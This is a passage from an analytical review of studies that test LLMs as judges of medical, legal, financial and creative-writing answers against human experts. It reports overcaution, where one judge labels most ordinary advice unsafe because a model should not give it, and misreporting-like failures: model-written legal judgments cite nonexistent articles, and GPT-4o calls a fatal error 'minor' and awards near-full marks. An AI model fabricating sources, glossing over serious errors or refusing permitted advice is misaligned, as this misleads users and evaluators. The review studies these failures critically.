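To see how common such cases were, the researchers had GPT-5 Mini compare the judges' explanations with the clinicians' notes. When a judge and a clinician both found an answer incomplete, the judge identified all or nearly all of the clinician's concerns in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2% and none in 30.2%. The paper describes most of these shared verdicts as coincidental, which seems too strong when the concerns overlapped in about 70% of them.

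The result looks worse when it includes the incomplete answers that judges failed to flag. Across all prompts in this analysis, the judges graded incomplete answers 17,484 times and passed them 8,759 times. They flagged the answer and fully identified the clinician's concerns only about 2,150 times, or 12%. This figure includes some very weak combinations of judge and prompt, so a developer who chose the best combination could expect to do better.

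When judges passed an incomplete answer, it was most often because they failed to detect the omission, which accounted for 49 to 77% of these errors depending on the prompt. When they rejected a complete answer, it was usually for leaving out something the clinician considered optional. On the three-point scale, worked examples cut the share of errors due to undetected omissions from 77% to 50%, but judges then more often detected an omission and treated it as minor.

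The comparison of explanations calls for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-5 Mini was also one of the judges, and the researchers gave it hand-labelled examples but did not report a separate test of its accuracy. Second, the study does not show how often two clinicians name the same omission, so it is hard to say how poor 24.6% is. A second clinician might have put the preeclampsia warning first and never thought of falling weights.

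### HealthBench and the physician ceiling

HealthBench's own validation looks much more favourable to judges. Its grader, GPT-4.1, checks the answer in a conversation against one criterion at a time, such as whether it states the right drug and dose. OpenAI used macro F1 to compare the grader's decisions with those of physicians.

Here macro F1 averages the F1 for met criteria and the F1 for unmet ones. Suppose a physician marks 80 criteria as met and 20 as unmet, and a grader correctly identifies 70 of the met criteria and 10 of the unmet ones. The grader agrees with the physician 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.875 for met criteria and 0.50 for unmet ones, so its macro F1 is 0.69.

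Li, Akhtar and colleagues report that the HealthBench grader's macro F1 against physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, compared with 0.569 to 0.730 for physicians against one another. (DeLucia and colleagues quote an F1 of 0.79 for GPT-4.1, so the two papers are probably citing different parts of the results.) By this measure, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It was not especially accurate in absolute terms, since the grader in the example also scores 0.69 and misses half of the unmet criteria.

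This result is compatible with the poor performance in the completeness study because grading is easier in HealthBench, where a physician has already decided what the answer needs to contain. The validation supports using GPT-4.1 to apply physicians' criteria, which is closer to grading with a reference answer than to independent clinical judgement.

### Testing each criterion separately

An LLM judge can be reliable on one aspect of an answer and useless on another. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five models and local clinicians answered the questions. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context.

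The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 was equivalent on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight.

Every judge failed on demographic bias, giving nearly all of the roughly 3,000 answers a perfect score when the clinicians saw problems in some of them. All the judges except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content. They were not as lenient about missing information, so a single "completeness" or "quality" score would have hidden the difference.

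Combining the judges into a jury helped little. The best weighted average was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, while a simple average was equivalent on only one. The weighted result may be optimistic because the researchers chose the weights to fit the clinicians' scores. Averaging can balance a lenient judge against a harsh one, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the judges make, as they did on demographic bias.

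Most of the judges' scores were further from the clinicians' for answers in Kinyarwanda than for answers in English, although GPT-OSS's scores were closer. The prompts contained no Rwandan clinical guidelines, and the researchers think adding them might narrow the gap.

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) show how uneven a judge can remain after tuning. They had models write second opinions on difficult published cases and used GPT-OSS-120B to score the opinions from 0 to 3 on eight quality criteria. Six physicians rated opinions on 110 of the cases. The researchers used 80 of these to tune the judge's instructions separately for each criterion and kept 30 to check the result.

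On held-out cases, the tuned judge's average error was 0.50 points for management plans, 0.63 for factual grounding, 1.07 for safety (slightly worse than before tuning) and 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. The 1.67 includes a penalty, probably for cases in which the judge gave no score, but it is still very poor, because a judge that always answered 1.5 could never be wrong by more than 1.5 points on this scale.

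Bokov and colleagues conclude that the models are weakest at turning good reasoning into a sound final conclusion, and next weakest on safety. The judge was also least accurate on these two criteria, so some of the apparent weakness may come from the judge's errors.

Bokov and colleagues also cite a multicentre study by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*. Ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. A few unusual physicians are unlikely to have caused the difference in a panel this large, but it does not show whether the physicians or the AI evaluators were right.

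### Is matching other physicians enough?

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that a judge should not be expected to agree with physicians more than physicians agree with one another. Results from HealthBench and MedHELM support this reply. In MedHELM, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between clinicians and a jury of models, and 0.43 among clinicians. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) extends the comparison to newer judges. On emergency-room cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, and physicians agreed with one another 88%.

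In the same study, a judge that reached the ceiling on one task could fall far below it on another. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians 28 to 30% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 68% of the time.

In the Rwandan study, the average kappa was 0.22 between judges and clinicians and 0.32 between clinicians. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the clinicians had met to discuss any scores that differed by more than one point and would probably have agreed less otherwise.

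A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other may still differ from them in more serious ways than they differ from each other. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers. They agree on 80, including 10 with a dangerous omission that both notice, and disagree on 20 borderline ones. A judge misses all 10 dangerous omissions, agrees with the physicians on the other 70 answers, and sides with each physician on half of the borderline ones. It then agrees with each physician on 80 answers, the same number on which they agree with each other.

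| Answers | Second physician agrees with the first | Judge agrees with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 70 clear cases | 70 | 70 |
| 10 dangerous omissions | 10 | 0 |
| 20 borderline cases | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

The judge also agrees with the second physician 80% of the time. By the usual comparison, it is as good as a physician, but it passes every dangerous answer.

The example is invented, but there is evidence that LLM judges and physicians apply different standards. In the Rwandan study, the judges' average kappa with one another was 0.53, more than double their 0.22 with clinicians. If judges applied the same standard as clinicians and differed only through random noise, they should not agree with one another so much more than with clinicians, so they seem to share a standard of their own.

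Judges and physicians also respond differently to difficult questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared nine judges with a panel of ten physicians on 3,800 questions, each with answers from five models. The physicians declined to give a verdict more often as questions seemed harder to them. Seven of the nine judges declined in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did. Because these judges almost always give a verdict, users don't get the warning that a physician's refusal would give them about a doubtful case.

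A better test would use answers on which several physicians independently agree, and count the serious errors the judge misses. Disagreement between physicians could not then explain those misses. The test would need to count them separately for each criterion, since a judge's good result on factual accuracy is weak evidence that it can judge safety.

A judge may also disagree with physicians because the judge is right, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Their clinicians were not neutral either, since they favoured answers from fellow clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family. Agreement rates cannot show which side is right, because every disagreement counts as an error by the judge. Finding out would take an independent standard, such as a clinical guideline that covers the case or a record of what happened to the patient.

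## Agreement with experts in law and finance

The statutes and court decisions cited in a legal answer have to exist, be in force, apply in the right jurisdiction and support the conclusion. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks whether a landlord can evict them without giving a reason, and a chatbot says yes, citing section 21 of the Housing Act 1988. Section 21 did allow such evictions, but it never covered Scotland, and Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish it. The answer would look well sourced, and an LLM judge that didn't know these facts would have little reason to reject it.

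A second difficulty is that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. In *SoK*, a review of automatic grading of legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that German examiners are not allowed to mark a well-argued solution as wrong merely because it departs from the model solution. Experts also disagree about marks, which, as in medicine, can limit how closely an LLM judge can agree with them. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each script using the same model solution, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

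### The Polish examination

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Applicants to join it need a legal qualification and five years' experience, and they sit an examination with a multiple-choice test, a written judgment and an interview. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the first two parts of the 2025 examination to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. Unlike human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings.

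The official committee marked the written judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same papers, using the committee's criteria and a twelve-point answer key.

| Paper by | Total (of 100): committee | GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | GPT-4o | Language (of 10): committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
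| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o's totals were 51 to 77 points higher than the committee's. All three papers would have passed on GPT-4o's marks, but the committee failed them all and considered their errors serious enough for disqualification. GPT-4o also hardly distinguished between the papers, scoring them within 5 points of each other, while the committee's marks spanned 29 points.

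The two sides agreed most on language and least on the law. The committee found that Claude cited nonexistent articles and misapplied real ones, while GPT-4.1 relied on irrelevant rulings and invented a legal problem. GPT-4.1's paper looked professional enough to impress even the committee at first.

GPT-4o had the answer key, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain its marks. According to the key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the contracting authority to ask the bidder for its missing documents. Bielik's judgment relied instead on Article 107(3), which restricts adding documents later. GPT-4o flagged this error, which was central to the case, but called it "a minor discrepancy" and gave the paper 28 of 30 points for legal provisions.

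The comparison has two weaknesses. The committee knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. GPT-4o was also not told that a fundamental error fails a paper. Still, neither weakness justifies giving 28 of 30 points for legal provisions to a paper that cites non-existent articles.

### What small samples can show

These three papers on one case show that an LLM judge can fail badly even with official criteria and an answer key. Estimating how often this happens, or how much GPT-4o overmarks legal writing in general, would take a much larger sample.

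Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, had more material, but still not enough for a firm estimate. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used two automatic methods to extract the passages behind its predictions in ten cases. A legal expert also picked out the important passages in each case. A second expert then judged whether each of the resulting 30 sets of passages supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to establish one.

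Three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 judged the same sets. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support. Researchers conventionally call both values "fair" agreement. Gemma 2 27B scored below zero on both measures. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Gemma's kappa on sufficiency to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30.

These differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.40, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Only two of the study's 18 intervals lie entirely above zero. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many sets of passages, or 120. Even a perfect record on a small sample is weak evidence, since a judge that makes a serious mistake on one answer in 20 has a 21% chance of making none on 30 answers.

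The study compared the judges with only one expert, so the level of agreement between experts is unknown. Many of the automatically extracted passages were also fragments such as "stated that, based", so the result is weak evidence of how well these models would grade a complete legal answer.

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had models play the parties and mediator in real Chinese civil disputes. LLM judges then rated how satisfied the parties were, how close they came to consensus and how likely the dispute was to end in court. For each measure, three legally qualified experts rated 50 cases on the same five-point scale. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with agreement among the experts as the ceiling for the LLM judges.

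| Measure | Between experts | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Litigation risk | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The judges seem to match the experts, but the comparison favours the judges. The first column averages agreement between pairs of experts, while the others compare each judge with the experts' majority vote, which is usually easier to match than a single expert's. On consensus, the judges agreed with each other at 0.82 to 0.91, far more than they agreed with the experts.

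Low agreement on satisfaction is to be expected, because the parties were simulated and nobody could ask them how they felt. None of the three measures tests whether a judge knows the law. When DeepSeek-V3 played the mediator, it cited only 30% of the legal provisions that experts listed for the disputes, and 36% with a search tool. A judge with the same knowledge would often not know which provisions a good answer needs.

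### Grading with lawyers' criteria

Several of the 19 studies in Nagl's review are favourable to LLM judges. Results are better when a lawyer has written criteria for the particular question. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), attorneys wrote yes-or-no criteria for legal research questions. On 341 of these, LLM judges from three providers agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. This comparison has the same bias as the mediation study's, but the LLM judges' agreement is still substantial.

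In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four US law-school examinations. With the professor's rubric, its marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, higher than with a bare prompt. The researchers reviewed the largest discrepancies and found mistakes by both the professor and the model.

*GradeLegal* (2026) suggests that such guidance can matter a lot. When GPT-5 received both the sample solution and the grading scheme for German exams, its agreement with human markers rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. These figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. However, the public-law set had only 16 scripts, and the same material made GPT-5.1 agree less with the markers. In another study in Nagl's review, open models graded German criminal-law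 scripts without a solution or rubric, and their marks barely correlated with the human ones.

A reference solution can also work when the scoring criteria are general. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, GPT-5.4-mini compares each answer with a reference solution and scores it on ten qualities, such as finding the issues and applying the law to the facts. According to Nagl, who worked on the benchmark, the model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three reviewers' scores. The model disagreed with the reviewers most about presentation and about answers that reached a result by a different route from the reference.

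As in the trivia study, a judge can rank answers well and still be too strict or too lenient, which matters in an examination with a pass mark. *BenGER*'s judge had a kappa of 0.60 on whether a script should pass. Using several judges may help. *GPBam* cites a study of German scripts in which pooling three models raised weighted kappa by up to 0.15 over the best single model, provided the models had the full grading material.

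Pairwise comparison can work better than a rubric, even for lawyers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their pairwise choices matched the intended order at a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better with pairwise comparison (0.38) than with a rubric (0.20). The artificial quality levels may have made comparison easier than it would be with real answers, which often differ in the issues they cover.

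A rubric also cannot settle a question it does not address. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 Thai bar-exam answers to three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro. The examiners and judges all had the same question, official marking rules and model answer. The rules were clear for ten of the answers, and the examiners and judges all gave those answers similar marks.

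The other five answers were to a question about when a director's acts bind the company. Three of them reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision, and the rules did not specify how many points to deduct for this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave scores in or near the 6-to-8 range, and none consistently gave 1 or 2.

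Three answers are very little evidence, and the judges may be right to side with the majority. But if the stricter reading is also legitimate, a panel of LLM judges would give a false impression that experts agree. Adding more judges would not help, because these 26 came from different companies and ranged from small models to the largest.

### How financial answers go wrong

Financial answers can also be wrong while reading well. Common errors include:

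- **Wrong period.** An answer gives a company's revenue for the calendar year when the question was about a financial year ending in June. The figure may be genuine and appear in the company's own reports.
- **Wrong unit.** A table states amounts in thousands of dollars, and the answer reads 4,200 as $4,200 instead of $4.2 million. Every later calculation can be correct and still give a useless result.
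- **Outdated rule.** An answer keeps a long office lease off the balance sheet, as companies often could before IFRS 16 replaced the previous accounting standard in 2019.
- **Unsuitable advice.** Someone saving for a house deposit they need next year is told to buy shares. What the answer says about long-term returns may be true, but this person cannot wait out a fall in the market.

The first two errors are easy to catch only with the source document. Catching an outdated rule requires current knowledge or a current reference. Suitability depends on the client, and the mistake is often that the chatbot never asked when the client would need the money. A judge then has to notice the missing question, and LLM judges were poor at spotting omissions in medical answers.

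Krumdick and colleagues found that LLM judges agree much more with financial professionals when given an expert's reference answer, which is encouraging for the first three kinds of error. The finding is less relevant to suitability, because each of their questions came with a worked answer, and personal advice seldom has one.

### Judging advice in regulated fields

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether judges give stable verdicts on advice when they have no reference. They started with 50 requests for advice in regulated industries or for automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or deciding on a visa extension. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variations of each with different names, places and currencies, which brought the total to 300. For comparison, the researchers prepared 56 requests involving more obvious harms, such as violence, self-harm and crime.

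GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests. Six judges then answered yes or no to six questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave enough warnings.

To test self-consistency, the researchers machine-translated the requests and responses from English into five languages. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each advice response in ten ways, for example more formally or with the verdict first. A consistent judge should give every version the same verdict. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the safety question, with raw agreement in brackets.

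| Judge | Advice, six languages | Obvious harms, six languages | Advice, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) | 0.34 (78%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) | 0.13 (99%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) | 0.65 (85%) |
| Command-A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) | 0.08 (98%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) | 0.49 (98%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) | 0.63 (98%) |

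Command-A had a low alpha of 0.09, even though its verdict changed between languages in only about 1% of comparisons. Alpha, like kappa, can be low when a judge gives nearly every response the same label. GPT-4o-mini gave every advice response the same verdict in all six languages, so its verdicts were consistent but did not distinguish between responses. It was also judging its own responses.

The rewording test is somewhat unfair because some versions endorsed the original advice more strongly and others hedged it, and a careful judge could consider the hedged versions safer.

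The researchers also measured how much the six judges agreed with one another. These are the results in English, again with raw agreement in brackets.

| Question | Advice | Obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (100%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
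| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

Agreement on whether advice was safe was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement probably comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. If five judges called every response safe and the sixth called every response unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 67% of the time and alpha would be about −0.2. The low agreement may therefore reflect a difference over policy more than random error. A developer could reduce this difference by stating in the prompt whether the chatbot is allowed to give such advice.

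The better results on obvious harms should also be read with caution, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave a standard disclaimer. Recognising a refusal is much easier than deciding whether a loan recommendation is sound.

The researchers also read some of Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi. The responses it judged often gave a prediction, such as a credit score of 700 to 750, with no warning that it might be wrong. Gemini often missed the lack of a warning. In one case it rated the Hindi version unsafe for lacking warnings but rated the English original safe.

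The study shows that a safety score for this kind of advice depends heavily on the choice of judge. No financial or legal professional labelled the responses, so the study cannot show which judge was most accurate.

### Which kinds of grading held up

In both fields, judges did best on narrow questions for which an expert had already supplied the standard. They did well at applying attorneys' yes-or-no criteria, comparing financial answers with an expert's worked answer, and checking answers about statutes against official ones. In the statute task, Chae and colleagues' judge rarely accepted a wrong answer. Models are also good at finding the facts needed for formal checks. In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees from 101 case descriptions with about 98% accuracy.

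LLM judges ranked whole exam scripts reasonably well when they marked them with a rubric or reference solution. There is less support for using the marks to decide who passes, and Nagl found no study that validates grading for credit without a human examiner.

LLM judges were unreliable when they had to supply the standard themselves. Examples include marking case solutions without a reference answer, deciding how much a missing citation matters when the rules do not cover it, and deciding whether advice is safe for a particular person.

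The Polish result does not fit this division neatly, because GPT-4o had both criteria and an answer key. But the criteria were broad. One was worth up to 30 points for choosing, interpreting and applying the law correctly, so GPT-4o had to decide how serious each error was. Separate questions, such as whether each cited article exists and whether the judgment applies Article 107(2), would make it harder for GPT-4o to excuse a fatal mistake. Karp and colleagues did not test this, and a lawyer would still have to decide in advance which mistakes are fatal.

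## Whose judgement of creative quality a judge is compared with

A lawyer can decide in advance which mistakes should fail an exam script, but nobody can write an answer key for a short story, because two very different stories written from the same prompt may both be good. The standard definition of creativity in research requires both novelty and value (some researchers say "appropriateness"). Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of words is also new.

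Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, applied this definition to single expressions. They had 26 professional writers read passages of fiction closely and mark whether expressions were original, made sense on their own and fitted the passage. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" met them, although its word sequences are common. GPT-5's "whisper that embarrassed the chairs" used much rarer sequences but did not fit its context. The writers gave a verdict of "not creative" about 91% of the time even for the quarter of expressions with the rarest word sequences.

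The definition does not specify whose opinion counts. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used the votes of Reddit users, and *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) used hired annotators who had been trained for the task. Saakyan and colleagues relied on professional writers. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) judged a poem's quality by where it had appeared.

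| Standard | Task | Leading prompted judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | Pick the more popular of two stories | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% correct |
| Trained annotators | Pick the better of two AI-written texts | Doubao 1.5 Pro | 68.7% correct in English |
| Professional writers | Find the expressions that writers called novel | GPT-5 | F1 of 0.41 (random picks: 0.10) |
| Place of publication | Rank poems in sets of 15 | Claude 3 Opus | Rank correlation of 0.87 |

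The results in the table use different scales and texts, so they can't isolate the effect of the standard. Comparing the same judge under two standards is more useful. DeepSeek-R1 picked the more popular Reddit story 71% of the time but agreed with the trained annotators on only 49% of English pairs and 52% of Chinese pairs. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 70%, 57% and 44% respectively. The texts and prompts changed along with the standard, but a developer who knew only the Reddit figures would have expected far more agreement with the trained annotators than either model showed.

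### Popular votes and trained reward models

The LitBench test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to shared prompts and readers vote on them. To make the votes a fairer measure, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so extra time online could not explain its lead. Longer stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

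The remaining signal is still popularity with one audience, Reddit users. When the researchers read 50 of the story pairs, they found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. They also wrote six judging prompts and used whichever worked best for each family of models. Three of the six asked the judge to predict Reddit votes instead of judging quality, so a judge's good score may partly reflect knowledge of what Reddit users like.

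Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the prompted judges at 73%, GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B only 58%. Fein and colleagues then trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, and the best reached 78%. One successful type, a Bradley–Terry model, gives each story a score r. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred story, r₂ is the score of the other one, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss has no term for creativity and is small when the preferred story scores much higher than the other.

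The researchers also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model selected the best and worst of each set, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the story the model ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The researchers take the result as evidence that the training generalises, and it does to some extent. But 57% is a large drop from 78%, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair, unless all the stories were very similar.

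General reward models do less well on LitBench. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six open ones, which scored 57 to 70%. Their own best model also scored 70%, although its training data included LitBench stories alongside maths, code and safety examples. The 78% figure may therefore depend on training only on data from this one forum, though the models differed in other ways too.

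### Trained annotators

Ying and colleagues designed WritingPreferenceBench to isolate taste. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by 20 language models. An automatic filter discarded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

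Nine of the 14 prompted judges beat chance in English and one fell below it, while in Chinese five were above chance and four below. The paper calls the judges' average of 53.9% statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is misleading as a description of the individual judges. The counts here treat a score as different from chance if it falls outside 47% to 53%, the range in which a judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would score about 95% of the time. Doubao 1.5 Pro, a ByteDance model, was right on 68.7% of the English pairs, far above that range.

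The average near 50% includes both judges that agree with the annotators more often than chance and judges that agree less often, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 42% in Chinese. A score well below 50% can mean that a judge tends to choose what the annotators disliked, or that it often failed to give a usable verdict.

It is harder to say how good 68.7% is. At least two of the three annotators agreed with every final label, so the average annotator must have matched the labels at least 67% of the time. If most pairs were split two to one, Doubao did about as well as a single annotator. If most were unanimous, it fell far short. (Doubao 1.5 Pro was also one of the 20 models that wrote the texts, and ByteDance researchers helped build the benchmark.)

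The paper also argues that judges are unstable across genres. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. These percentages correspond to 20 of 25 pairs and 8 of 23. With 25 pairs, a judge whose true accuracy is 60% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 80%. The abstract's range of 18.2% to 81.8% matches scores on Chinese poetry that are consistent with 2 and 9 correct out of just 11 pairs.

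The scripts do seem different, because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them in English. However, every judge saw the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could have lowered all the scores. It would take many more scripts to tell whether judges are bad at the genre.

Some of the reward-model results are doubtful for another reason. Nvidia's AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores in seven of eight genres, and both average 46.8%, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Both rows count towards the 52.7% average for reward models that output a score directly, and the Skywork row is part of the paper's evidence that larger models do no better.

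The paper also did not fully isolate taste. It describes the texts as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The genres are broad and include meeting minutes and product manuals. In English, Doubao scored highest on functional and promotional writing, at about 74%, compared with 71% on fiction and 57% on humour.

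### Does reasoning help a judge of writing?

Results on the two benchmarks seem to conflict about whether a model should reason before it chooses. Fein and colleagues trained one kind of reward model to name the better story immediately and another to write out its reasoning first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1. The reasoning version was less accurate, at 72% compared with 78%. Ying and colleagues report that reward models with explicit reasoning reach 81.8%, and conclude that judging taste may require such reasoning.

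Only one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8%, and it did so in English. Across both languages, the three reasoning reward models averaged 64.6%, which is 12 points above the models that score directly, not 29. All three come from the RM-R1 family, and they differ from the other reward models in training as well as in their use of reasoning. The LitBench comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because its two versions differ less, but it covers only reasoning learned by imitating another model's explanations. Models like RM-R1 instead learn mainly from whether their final choice is correct.

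Li, Wang and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model on LitBench, and it scored 65%. Several prompted judges in the original LitBench study scored higher, so the RM-R1 family's success on another benchmark did not carry over to LitBench.

There is little evidence that reasoning helps prompted judges. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between reasoning capability and accuracy. Their best judge in English, Doubao 1.5 Pro, is not a reasoning model, while the reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%. Fein and colleagues found that judges' verdicts were more often right when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations hardly mattered.

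### Results with newer judges

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs, as part of a larger benchmark called LongJudgeBench. It presented each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chooses the first text has an accuracy of 50%. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives accuracy on the pairs where the judge chose the same text in both orders.

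| Judge | Accuracy | Verdict changed with order | Accuracy on stable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55.4% |

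None of the four newest models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6) beat Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025. With 263 pairs, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but the newer models' large general improvements have not brought a large improvement on this task. Models released later in 2026 could still do better. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57% and made almost no difference to the others.

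The table also shows two kinds of failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually changed its verdict when the texts swapped places, but it was right on 72 of the 100 pairs where its verdict stayed the same. These stable pairs are probably easier, so the 72% probably overstates the judge's accuracy, but a developer could still use it by sending the unstable pairs to people. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict but was right on only 57% of its stable pairs. Swapping the order cannot fix that, because the judge consistently applies a standard that differs from the annotators'.

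The human labels are the same ones that Ying and colleagues collected, so any flaws in them affect both sets of results.

### What place of publication measures

The most favourable figure for an LLM judge of creative writing comes from a study by Sawicki and colleagues, who used 90 poems that other researchers had assembled in 2015. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a web forum for beginners, where they had received no positive feedback. The judges ranked the poems by quality within 100 random sets of 15, each containing five poems from each group. Sawicki's team averaged each poem's positions and compared the resulting order with the three groups. The rank correlation was 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o, both 2024 models.

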